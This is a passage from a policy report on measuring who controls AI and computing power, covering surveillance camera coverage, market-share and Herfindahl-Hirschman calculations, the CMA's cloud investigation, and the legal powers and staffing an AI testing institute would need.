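P = 1 − (1 − h)^k

One camera with h = 0.95 identifies 95% of the people who pass it. Ten cameras with h = 0.3 identify about 97% of the people who pass all ten, if their misses are independent. In practice they are not, because someone in a mask may defeat every camera. A country with mediocre software and a dense network may therefore watch its people more closely than a country that buys the software that did best in NIST's test, so a monitor would need to measure both accuracy and camera density.

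Testing the software would not show whose names are on the watchlist, who put them there, or what happens to a person after a match. A low hit rate also wouldn't prove that a network gives its owner no power. The Chinese study found less unrest where the police had bought more face recognition, but its results don't show whether the software caught protesters or whether people stayed at home because they expected it to. If fear is part of the reason, cameras that fail a test could still keep people off the streets for as long as the public believes they work. Publishing the failure might weaken that effect, which would give the government a reason to keep an institute away from its cameras.

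## How are AI market shares measured, and what do they miss?

Companies also prefer to keep their records private, but competition authorities can order them to hand the records over and have decades of experience reading them. Authorities usually measure a company's economic weight by its market share, which is its portion of a market's total sales, use or capacity. To calculate this share, they first have to define the market.

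### Where a market ends

A market is a group of products that customers would accept in place of one another, within some geographic area. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains how it draws the boundary in *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025), the provisional report of its cloud computing investigation. The CMA imagines a single company that sells every product in the proposed market. If that company could profitably impose a small but lasting price rise, commonly 5%, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would leave, the market must also include whatever they would switch to.

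How many customers count as too many depends on the profit margin. The largest loss of sales at which the price rise still breaks even is

L = t / (t + m)

where t is the price rise and m is the margin, both as fractions of the original price. Suppose an AI company charges $100 for work that costs it $55, so that m is 0.45. A 5% rise then breaks even if the company loses 10% of its sales.

The CMA often uses this test only to think about customers' choices. In the cloud investigation, it had to decide whether computing on specialised AI chips competes with computing on ordinary processors. One cloud company told the CMA that ordinary processors could also train and run AI models, but its internal documents on AI infrastructure discussed investment only in AI chips. The CMA's earlier review of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) had found AI chips at least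 twice as fast. The CMA also cited an estimate that building a model on older AI chips would be at least 33 times more expensive than on the newest ones, and ordinary processors would presumably cost even more. In its final decision, *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the CMA treated the two kinds of computing as not substitutable.

Companies have a stake in how regulators define a market. Amazon, the largest cloud company in the provisional figures, objected that the CMA had ignored the computers that businesses keep on their own premises and the finished software they use over the internet. Including them would have reduced Amazon's share by enlarging the market.

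The market boundary matters even more for AI models, because their abilities change so quickly. Dozens of suppliers offer models that can hold a conversation. But in early April 2026, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, so a market limited to models that can do this had one supplier. By late July, four closed models and the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed it.

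### Revenue, use and capacity

Authorities can calculate shares from revenue, use or capacity. The CMA considers revenue typically the most direct measure of demand because it reflects differences in price and quality. For AI models, however, revenue and use can lead to opposite conclusions, as in this invented market.

| Company | Price per million tokens | Tokens processed per month | Monthly revenue | Share of revenue | Share of tokens |
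|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | 10 trillion | $60 million | 60% | 10% |
| B | $1 | 30 trillion | $30 million | 30% | 30% |
| C | $1 | 60 trillion, of which 10 trillion on its own servers | $10 million | 10% | 60% |

Company C publishes its model's parameters, so other companies run most of the work on their own machines and pay C nothing. A competition authority worried about high prices would look at A, but someone worried about hidden loyalties in a widely used model would look at C.

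In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 did some cyber tasks as reliably as Claude Opus 4.6 for about 60% less money. If customers moved that work to GLM, the market's total revenue would fall while use stayed the same.

The best public figures on AI developers also rank OpenAI and Anthropic differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 28% of the combined compute of five developers at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 20%. But Stein's study of tools for AI agents found far more traces of Anthropic's Claude Code than of OpenAI's products. Neither source measures the whole market, since Epoch covers only five developers and Stein only one kind of software.

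Revenue from AI is also hard to separate from other revenue. Microsoft has added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its software subscriptions, and *UK watchdog proposes tougher scrutiny of Microsoft software* (Dhar, 2026) reports that the CMA is investigating whether the company misled customers into paying more as a result. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of a subscription pays for Copilot and how much for Word. When a cloud company resells a developer's model, both may record the same customer's payment as revenue. A company's internal use of its own models brings in no revenue, so a developer that kept its best model to itself would lose market share.

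### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise all the shares in a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred companies with 1% each score 100. A market with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% scores 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by that score gives about 3.3, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so the 40% company contributes more than half of the total. If the two smallest companies merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority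 treats a market above 1,000 as concentrated and one above 2,000 as highly concentrated.

The index measures how unevenly companies divide a market, regardless of which company leads. In the invented market above, the index is 4,600 whether shares are measured by revenue or by tokens, although A leads on revenue and C leads on tokens.

The supply chain behind AI models scores much higher than 3,000. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales, which alone contributes 6,889 points. They also report that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, which contributes about 8,100 points in that market. They don't explain how they counted the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves when calculating Nvidia's share. This could make a real difference, because Google's own chips are about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

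### What the CMA found in the cloud market

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began studying cloud computing in 2022 and passed the case to the CMA a year later. The CMA sent just over 300 information requests to more than 100 companies and organisations. It held over 70 calls and three formal hearings, made three site visits, and commissioned interviews with customers. It let the companies' outside lawyers and economists check parts of its analysis under confidentiality rules.

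To calculate shares, the CMA combined revenue figures from 11 cloud companies with estimates from two market research firms, IDC and Synergy. Staff sorted some companies' services by hand into infrastructure, where customers rent processing, storage and networking, and platforms, where they rent tools for building and running applications. The figures still included some revenue from computing on AI chips, because the companies' data did not always separate it, but the CMA believed the amount was small.

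The CMA publishes shares as ranges to protect business secrets.

| | Provisional report, 2023 | Final decision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: Amazon | 40–50% | 30–40% |
| Infrastructure: Microsoft | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Infrastructure: Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Platforms: Amazon | 20–30% | 10–20% |
| Platforms: Microsoft | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Platforms: Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Amazon's reported share of platforms fell within a year, at least partly because the method changed. The provisional report put it at 20–30% in every year from 2020 to 2023, while the final decision describes it as stable at 10–20% since 2020. These ranges conflict for the same years, probably in part because the provisional shares covered British customers and the final decision defines the market as Britain and the European Economic Area.

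The provisional report put the HHI above 3,000 for infrastructure and above 1,900 for platforms throughout 2020 to 2023. The platform figure is less reliable. In 2020, the five named companies could have contributed at most about 1,550 points, based on their published share ranges. The other 350 or more must come from the "other" companies, which held 40–50% of the market and were partly lumped together by the research firms. A 50% share would add only 50 points if split equally among fifty companies, but 2,500 if held by one. The CMA acknowledged this problem and relied more on market shares than on the HHI. Amazon argued that its own calculations showed falling concentration, and the CMA replied that the fall appeared only in 2023, after years of stability.

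Much of the final decision concerns evidence that market shares leave out. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud companies each year, partly because of fees for moving data out. Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. Amazon and Google also sometimes paid Microsoft more for its software than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. This is an exercise of power in Dahl's sense, because Microsoft could raise its rivals' costs, and market shares would not reveal it. To illustrate the stakes, the CMA calculated that British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above the competitive level, but it did not claim to have measured an overcharge.

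In its decision, the CMA said that AI had yet to materially alter competition between cloud companies. That conclusion may already be out of date. British customers spent £10.5 billion (about $13 billion) on cloud services in 2024, while OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on them worldwide in 2025. A few AI developers could soon account for much of the market's growth, and the CMA expected AI to matter more over time.

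The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. It recommended that its board consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status", which would let the agency impose rules on them. The board decided otherwise in March 2026. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* explains that the CMA accepted promises from both companies to lower exit fees and make their services work more easily with other clouds. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes the promises as non-binding.

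The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software instead, and on 16 October it proposed giving the company strategic market status in that field. A large market share is not enough to meet the legal test. According to Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), a company must have substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance and enough turnover. The CMA provisionally found that neither AI nor the move to the cloud would erode Microsoft's power within five years. Microsoft disagrees, and the CMA expects to decide by February 2027.

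The CMA is also still working on the cloud market. Its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records its view in October that the companies could do more, and its request on 19 November for evidence about two technical features of cloud services. Four years after Ofcom started this work, the CMA knows the cloud market in great detail but has not imposed any rules on it. If a monitor of AI models took as long, every model would have changed by the time it reported.

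### Partnerships and shared suppliers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have partnerships with AI developers, and the CMA provisionally found that these may shape competition in AI chips and in access to models. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined three of them: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights, along with certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services.

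A cloud company's investment in a customer can inflate its market share. Suppose cloud company X has $40 billion in revenue and its competitors have $60 billion. X invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on X's cloud. X's share of revenue rises from 40% to about 45%, although the added $10 billion came from X itself.

Stakes in a rival cause a different problem. In the market with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, suppose the 30% company buys a right to a quarter of the 20% company's profits, without any say in running it. The HHI stays at 3,000, even though the 30% company now gains less from taking the other's customers. Economists can adjust the index by adding

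β × sᵢ × sⱼ

where β is the part of company j's profits that goes to company i. Here that is 0.25 × 30 × 20 = 150, which gives 3,150. If the stake came with full control, the two companies would in effect be one, and the index would be 4,200. Which figure is right depends on the contract, and the FTC could read such contracts because it had ordered the companies to hand them over.

Several models can also depend on one supplier. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers may have many models to choose from while a few companies control the infrastructure underneath. The article reviews existing research and includes no measurements of its own, but a hypothetical case shows how this could happen. If the companies with 40%, 20% and 10% of the model market all rent from one cloud company, and the company with the other 30% rents from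 another, the two cloud companies' shares are 70% and 30%.

| Layer | Who holds it | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four companies: 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 3,000 |
| Cloud | Two companies: 70%, 30% | 5,800 |
| Chips | One company: 100% | 10,000 |

A monitor that looked only at models would miss the 5,800 and the 10,000. Companies can also be linked across layers, as when Anthropic agreed to rent a data centre from xAI, a competing developer. Model market shares count the two as separate companies and don't show this link.

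Exclusive supply has a similar effect on individual customers. If a hospital keeps its records in a cloud that offers only one company's model, it faces something close to a monopoly, even if the national index is 3,000. Few customers switch, which suggests that many are in roughly this position. National shares therefore reflect the choice customers had when they signed up better than the choice they have now.

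### When one government can order every company

If one government gained the power to order all four companies in the earlier example to serve or refuse a customer, the index would stay at 3,000, because gaining that power wouldn't change any company's sales. But one actor would then decide who gets a model.

Suppose that each company would refuse to serve a critical newspaper with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is

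0.1⁴ = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. If the government would order a refusal with a probability of 10%, and all four companies would obey, the newspaper's risk is about 10%, roughly a thousand times as high. Competition protects the newspaper only if the companies decide separately.

Governments already use some powers over AI companies that market shares don't measure. US export controls on Mythos and Fable overrode Anthropic's decisions about whom to supply, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company with the Defense Production Act. Stead and Hobbs list seizing AI systems through policy, force or coercion as one way an actor could suddenly gain a large advantage. Such a seizure would not immediately change a company's market share.

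Conversely, a high index can accompany a stronger check on the state, because strong companies can restrain a government. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, could afford to sue, and won in a California court. A market of a hundred small suppliers would have an index of about 100, but perhaps none of them could risk losing billions of dollars in business to make the same stand.

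But the competition that protects a newspaper from its suppliers also helps a government get around a refusal. Suppose each company independently has a 50% chance of refusing to supply a system for mass surveillance. A monopoly would refuse half the time, but all four companies would refuse only one time in 16. Hegseth used this argument when he told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

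Competition authorities usually count a government's freedom to switch AI suppliers as a benefit. The CMA says that governments increasingly need to be able to choose, switch and combine digital services, especially AI, for resilience and "strategic autonomy". That makes sense if the danger is a company dictating terms to an elected government, but it is less reassuring if the danger is the government itself. Companies are an imperfect check in any case, because their executives answer to shareholders and may refuse a government's demands only when refusing suits the business.

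Economic power can also turn into political power without any change in market shares. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller cloud providers complained that the largest ones have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. These competitors have something to gain from the complaint, but lobbying registers and officials' diaries could partly test it. A monitor would need to record such contacts with officials alongside each company's market share, as well as which governments can give the company orders and whether it has ever refused one.

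### Testing whether one model can replace another

Which products belong to the same market depends on what customers could use instead, and evaluators can test whether a cheaper model does the same work. An institute could sample tasks from insurers, hospitals and software companies, run them on every leading model, and record the quality and cost. If five models did a hospital's work equally well, a price rise for one should lead the hospital to switch to another. If only one could do the work, that model might be a market of its own, no matter how many other chatbots were on sale.

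In AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, an Opus customer who had only the tested tasks could already save 60% by switching to GLM. Customers who stay with Opus must have another reason, such as harder tasks that GLM can't do, concern about a Chinese supplier, or the cost of rebuilding their software. A 5% rise in the price of Opus might not make them switch either. Such tests can identify possible switches, but researchers need customers' records and interviews to learn which ones customers actually make.

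An institute's engineers could help answer some of the technical questions now before the CMA. Microsoft says that Copilot and its other products are open and let customers use competing services alongside them, according to Dhar. The CMA wants to know whether rival AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms. An institute could give Copilot and several rivals the same tasks in the same Word files and mailboxes, and compare which data each one could reach. The evidence requested in November concerns Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines, and the systems that control who may access what. Engineers could measure how many hours it takes to move a sample application from one cloud to another.

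Evaluators would still have most of the CMA economists' work left to do. They would have to estimate how customers respond to prices, decide whether a discount harms competitors, and work out how a stake or an exclusive contract changes a company's incentives. They would also need accountants to analyse profits. The CMA's *Appendix E Profitability analysis* examines the worldwide profits of the largest cloud companies and separates out public cloud services where it can. When Microsoft uses the same data centre for its cloud customers, Copilot and OpenAI's models, someone has to divide the cost of the building among them, and a different division could make an ordinary profit look like a sign of market power.

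## Which legal powers would an institute need?

The CMA could examine Microsoft's accounts because the law required Microsoft to supply them. AISI has no such legal power, so it depends on developers' goodwill. It became clear in September 2026 that it also depends on the goodwill of the American government.

### The dispute over British access

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the White House wanted to make sure the systems were secure before sharing them with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

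Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter, published in September, in which AISI said that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the restriction reported on 24 September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 are unclear. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to a request from the White House, but Bloomberg had reported earlier that Anthropic gave no explanation.

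The White House gave way in less than three weeks, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report relayed by LBC. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", which is Google's. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not show whether their models were available again. In November AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so OpenAI's models were available by then. Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last, and the Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

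Developers gain something from model tests, but a cloud company would have less reason to hand over its customer list. It could refuse even if the US government had no objection.

A British law compelling access would not fully solve the problem either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could order a foreign developer to submit its models before selling them in Britain. That would put pressure on a company with many British customers, but much less on one that keeps its best model for its own use. If the American government forbade an American company from giving the access Britain required, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments.

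### Powers that already exist

Several other bodies can already compel answers that a monitor of AI power would want.

| Who can ask | Who must answer | Penalty for refusing | Who may see the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Companies with information relevant to its investigations | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of daily turnover for each day of delay | The CMA, and certain other bodies for purposes listed in law |
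| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Most companies in American commerce, but not banks | About $700 a day, or punishment for contempt if a company defies a court order | The FTC, and law enforcement agencies that promise secrecy |
| European Commission | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, and foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with it |
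| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | American federal agencies | A lawsuit, but no fine | GAO and Congress, with the agency's secrecy rules still in force |
| State of California | Large developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million per violation | State officials, who may pass incident reports to the federal government |
| Britain's data protection regulator | Anyone who handles personal data, including the police | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The regulator, whose staff commit a crime if they disclose data without authority |

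If a company with $50 billion in turnover refused to answer for a year, the CMA could fine it $500 million before adding any daily penalty, the Commission could fine it $1.5 billion, and the FTC's daily penalties would total about $255,000. Congress set the FTC's penalty at $100 a day in 1914 and has since let it rise only with inflation, so the FTC's main leverage is its ability to go to court.

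### Compute

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered much of what Epoch AI has to estimate. Companies would have reported every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or if they had a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a peak speed above 10²⁰ calculations per second. A cluster at that limit would need about 100,000 H100 chips at the precision common in training. Running at full speed, it would reach the training threshold in

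10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or just under 12 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies at first.

Under one proposed reporting rule, the government would have learned where computing clusters were, how large they were and who possessed the trained models. Another proposal, from January 2024, covered rented compute, which is harder to observe. It would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Neither rule was final when President Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind the first.

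For the 2024 rule, Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Companies that wilfully refuse risk a fine of up to $10,000, and the individuals responsible risk a year in prison. The act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A president could therefore have decided whether to publish the figures, which is a weakness if the aim is to monitor the president's own power. Congress also has to renew the authority periodically.

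Export licences provide some of the same information. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. By 11 May, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If every chip were as fast as an H100, the total would equal about 4% of the compute that companies worldwide had bought by the end of 2025. But none of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted the shipments. Licence records name the buyers, which Nvidia's accounts do not, but they don't show whether the buyers received the chips.

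The European Commission can demand the records that model providers must keep of how much computation and energy they used to train each model. It sent its first requests to providers in August 2026, when its enforcement powers took effect. If the records aren't enough, it can test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Of the powers in the table, this is the closest to what the institutes do. But the records describe one model at a time, and they would not show who owns the chips a developer rented or who else uses them.

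State laws cover less compute but apply to developers' internal models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from these models. That partly addresses AISI's concern about models that never go on sale. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths and damage, so a company that used a secret model to beat its competitors or win lawsuits would not have to report that use.

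A monitor of compute would need a power broader than any of these. Chip sellers, data centre owners and cloud companies would have to report sales, locations and large leases as of the same date each quarter, so that the monitor could compare one company's answers with another's. If a cloud company reported leasing 100,000 chips to a developer that reported renting 60,000, an inspector could start by investigating that difference.

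### Government use

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to federal agencies' records. In 2023, it checked 23 agencies' lists of AI uses. If an agency refuses to provide records, GAO can send a formal request, wait 20 days, report the refusal to the president and Congress, and sue after another 20 days. The president or the budget director can block a lawsuit over certain internal or law enforcement records by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work.

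GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 over a similar question, who had met with his energy policy task force. A judge dismissed the case because GAO's head had not suffered the kind of injury that allows someone to sue, and GAO did not appeal. Congress confirmed in 2017 that GAO may go to court for records, but the case shows how hard it can be to get even a list of meetings from people near the president.

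GAO can press agencies for records because it works for Congress, but an institute inside the executive would be asking other parts of its own branch. In Britain, one department usually cannot take another to court because both act for the Crown, and a fine would only move money within the government. To get records from an unwilling ministry, AISI would need an order from the prime minister or would have to sit outside the ministries.

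Lau and colleagues report that Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Committees could learn a great deal about particular systems through subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents. But a committee chooses its targets for political reasons and rarely repeats the same questions every year. Measuring change over time would require a standing duty to report.

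### Surveillance

Britain's data protection regulator may have the most useful existing power for measuring surveillance. It can require a police force to provide information or allow an inspection, so it could in principle ask how many faces are on a watchlist, how many searches officers ran and who approved them. These facts distinguished the two invented countries with identical scores on Feldstein's index. But the regulator has this power to check whether a force obeys data protection law, not to measure surveillance nationally. A monitor would need a law requiring every force to report the same figures each year, whether or not anyone suspected a breach.

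The United States has no comparable national regulator. GAO can examine the FBI, but most of the 6,000 jurisdictions in the *Atlas of Surveillance* are local, so its volunteers rely on public records. The FTC could instead order the main American sellers of face recognition and number plate readers to list their police customers, the number of cameras and the date of each contract. The lists would cover forces that never answer records requests, but not systems that an agency built itself or bought abroad.

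### Markets

Existing legal powers cover market data best. The CMA's cloud investigation and the FTC's study of AI partnerships both used compulsory demands for information, and a competition authority would need few, if any, new powers to calculate shares of AI revenue.

Under a 2024 law, the CMA may also require a company that has strategic market status, or is being investigated for it, to carry out a specified demonstration. Microsoft is being investigated for this status over its business software. The CMA could therefore order it to show what Copilot and a competitor's assistant can each access in the same mailbox, and AISI's engineers could help design the test.

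The European Commission can also ask developers about a model's reach. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it, and the number of individual users counts too. Neither AISI nor CAISI, the American centre, can require a developer to disclose how many businesses or individual users a model has reached.

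### Why the answers stay locked away

In most cases, the law forbids an institute from borrowing data that others have collected, so borrowing wouldn't remove the need for new powers. The CMA's staff can go to prison for up to two years for disclosing information about a business without legal authority. Companies answer more fully when they know that competitors won't read the answers, and publishing recent prices or contract terms could help the companies coordinate.

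Aggregate figures can reveal secrets too. Suppose two companies share the whole cloud market, and the monitor publishes only the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). If the larger company's percentage share is s, then

s = 50 + √((HHI − 5,000) / 2)

If two companies hold the whole market, anyone can work out from a concentration index of 5,800 that their shares are 70% and 30%. Published totals can also reveal individual figures. If three companies lease out 60,000, 30,000 and 2,000 chips, the second can subtract its own figure from the total of 92,000 and estimate the largest company's at 62,000, only about 3% too high. Statistical offices withhold figures when one contributor could estimate another's this closely. Because a few companies hold most AI compute, a monitor would often have to publish ranges, as the CMA does, or wait until the figures are out of date.

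A public body needs a legal provision, called a gateway, to pass data privately to another public body. British competition law has one that lets the CMA share information with bodies that need it for functions under listed laws. AISI has no functions under any law, so no existing law could be listed to cover it. The CMA could still show AISI's staff some of its evidence if that helped with one of the CMA's own investigations. In the United States, the FTC may give confidential information to law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it secret and use it only for law enforcement. This excludes CAISI, which is not a law enforcement agency.

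A legal gateway for a monitor of AI power might allow the competition, data protection and export control authorities to give the institute information they already hold, if the institute needs it to measure who controls AI systems and computing power. The institute could not use the data for anything else, pass them on, or publish them in a form that revealed an individual company's figures. Anyone who broke these restrictions would commit an offence. The authorities would keep a log of what they shared, and an independent person would inspect it.

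The limit on what the records may be used for would matter most to the companies. Without it, a cloud company that reported a large lease to the institute would have to worry that the record might lead to a tax inquiry or help a minister put pressure on its customer.

The definition of "the institute" would also matter, because AISI is legally part of its ministry and data given to AISI would legally go to the ministry. A gateway would have to bar ministers and other officials from seeing the records, or Parliament would have to create a separate body to receive them.

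A complete record of who rents which chips and which police force searches for whom would also be useful to anyone who wanted to abuse it. More generally, Fist and colleagues advise against new AI regulatory machinery that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A monitor could reduce the danger by collecting totals instead of names wherever totals are enough. For face searches, it needs only the number each police force makes.

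### The security agencies

None of these powers would let a testing institute inspect its own government's security agencies. GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In Britain, a minister can sign a national security certificate that exempts personal data from the data protection regulator's demands, although people directly affected can challenge the certificate before a tribunal.

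Other overseers do see some of this work. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has a statutory right of access to the intelligence agencies' documents and technical systems. The commissioner checks whether the agencies use surveillance powers lawfully. A monitor would also ask how much AI has increased what an agency can do with its existing powers. If an agency used to read 1,000 intercepted conversations a week and a model now lets it read a million, every interception might still be lawful.

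In practice, a testing institute could probably enter an intelligence agency only by invitation and to examine a system's performance. AISI already designs its cyber tests with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, and the American centre develops tests with the NSA. These relationships give the institutes security-cleared staff and some trust inside the agencies, but they also make it awkward for an institute to publish anything the agencies dislike.

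### Reporting on one's own ministers

Many people would doubt a ministry's report on the power of its own ministers, even if every number in it were right, and the American centre's silence since June gives them reason to. A case in November shows how direct the conflict of interest could become. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia shares linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. CAISI is part of that department, so any report it wrote on who controls the world's chips would have to cover the department's own role.

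A law could protect such a report by requiring the institute to publish on a fixed date, send its findings directly to parliament, and mark every passage that ministers removed, giving the reason. The UK has a similar arrangement for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose annual report the prime minister must lay before Parliament. After consulting the commissioner, the prime minister may leave out parts on grounds that include harm to national security.

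Security of office also helps. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress, whereas the American centre lost two directors between April and July. AISI is less exposed, but it has no duty to publish. The prime minister asked it to release the November letter about companies' internal models, and a less willing prime minister could have kept the letter private.

For an institute to answer to parliament, it also needs an obligation to meet with committees, not just a law that says it is accountable. On 7 September, the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026), which has since been renamed, wrote to AISI's director that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed until that week. AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for party conferences. AISI's staff may have been busy that summer, but a committee can't make a body answer questions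 if it isn't obliged to attend.

These duties would protect the report more than the evidence behind it. Ministers who could not censor a finding might still withhold records from the institute, so it would need a right to data as well as a duty to publish. If someone refused to provide data, the institute should at least have to publish the refusal.

### Proposals to put the institutes into law

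In January 2025, the British government promised to give AISI a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. When an MP asked that July whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister did not say yes or no, but replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By April 2026, Narayan was describing AISI's role as building an evidence base for government decisions.

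In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, likewise asked companies to be transparent and to work with AISI when he spoke to MPs at the end of November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plans, including an AI committee of the cabinet and a share of £500 million in new money for testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but mentions no bill to give AISI powers. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Officials could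 learn more from this about who runs the buildings, but not about who rents the chips.

MPs want to go further. Their November report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator that could stop training or deployment, while AISI would stay separate and supply technical evidence (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). AISI would then not have to punish the companies whose cooperation it needs. But all ten gaps concern the safety of AI systems, and a government could fill every one without learning who owns the compute or which ministries use the models.

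A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel comes closer to covering compute. It would ban superintelligent AI and require monitoring of the resources needed to build it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill lacks government support, and few such bills become law.

In the United States, a House discussion draft in June would have authorised $100 million a year for the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have required GAO to evaluate federal agencies' progress in adopting AI and added questions about AI to the surveys of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those surveys would give a monitor better figures on how AI is spreading. But GAO would have looked for laws that slow AI down, rather than examining who controls the systems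 once agencies have them.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved a smaller version on 25 June, with $20 million a year. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. No part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Senate's own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would authorise the centre to write guidance and develop benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The standards would be voluntary under both the June draft and the Senate bill.

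The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The centre is part of that department, so it might see reports that it doesn't get under any voluntary agreement. The original bill would also have replaced state safety laws, including California's, but Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Any of these bills that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

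## Which staff would an institute need, and who else could do the work?

New legal powers would give an institute access to contracts, company accounts and police logs, and it would need staff who can read them. Most people at the institutes developed their skills by working on AI models.

### Who works at the institutes now

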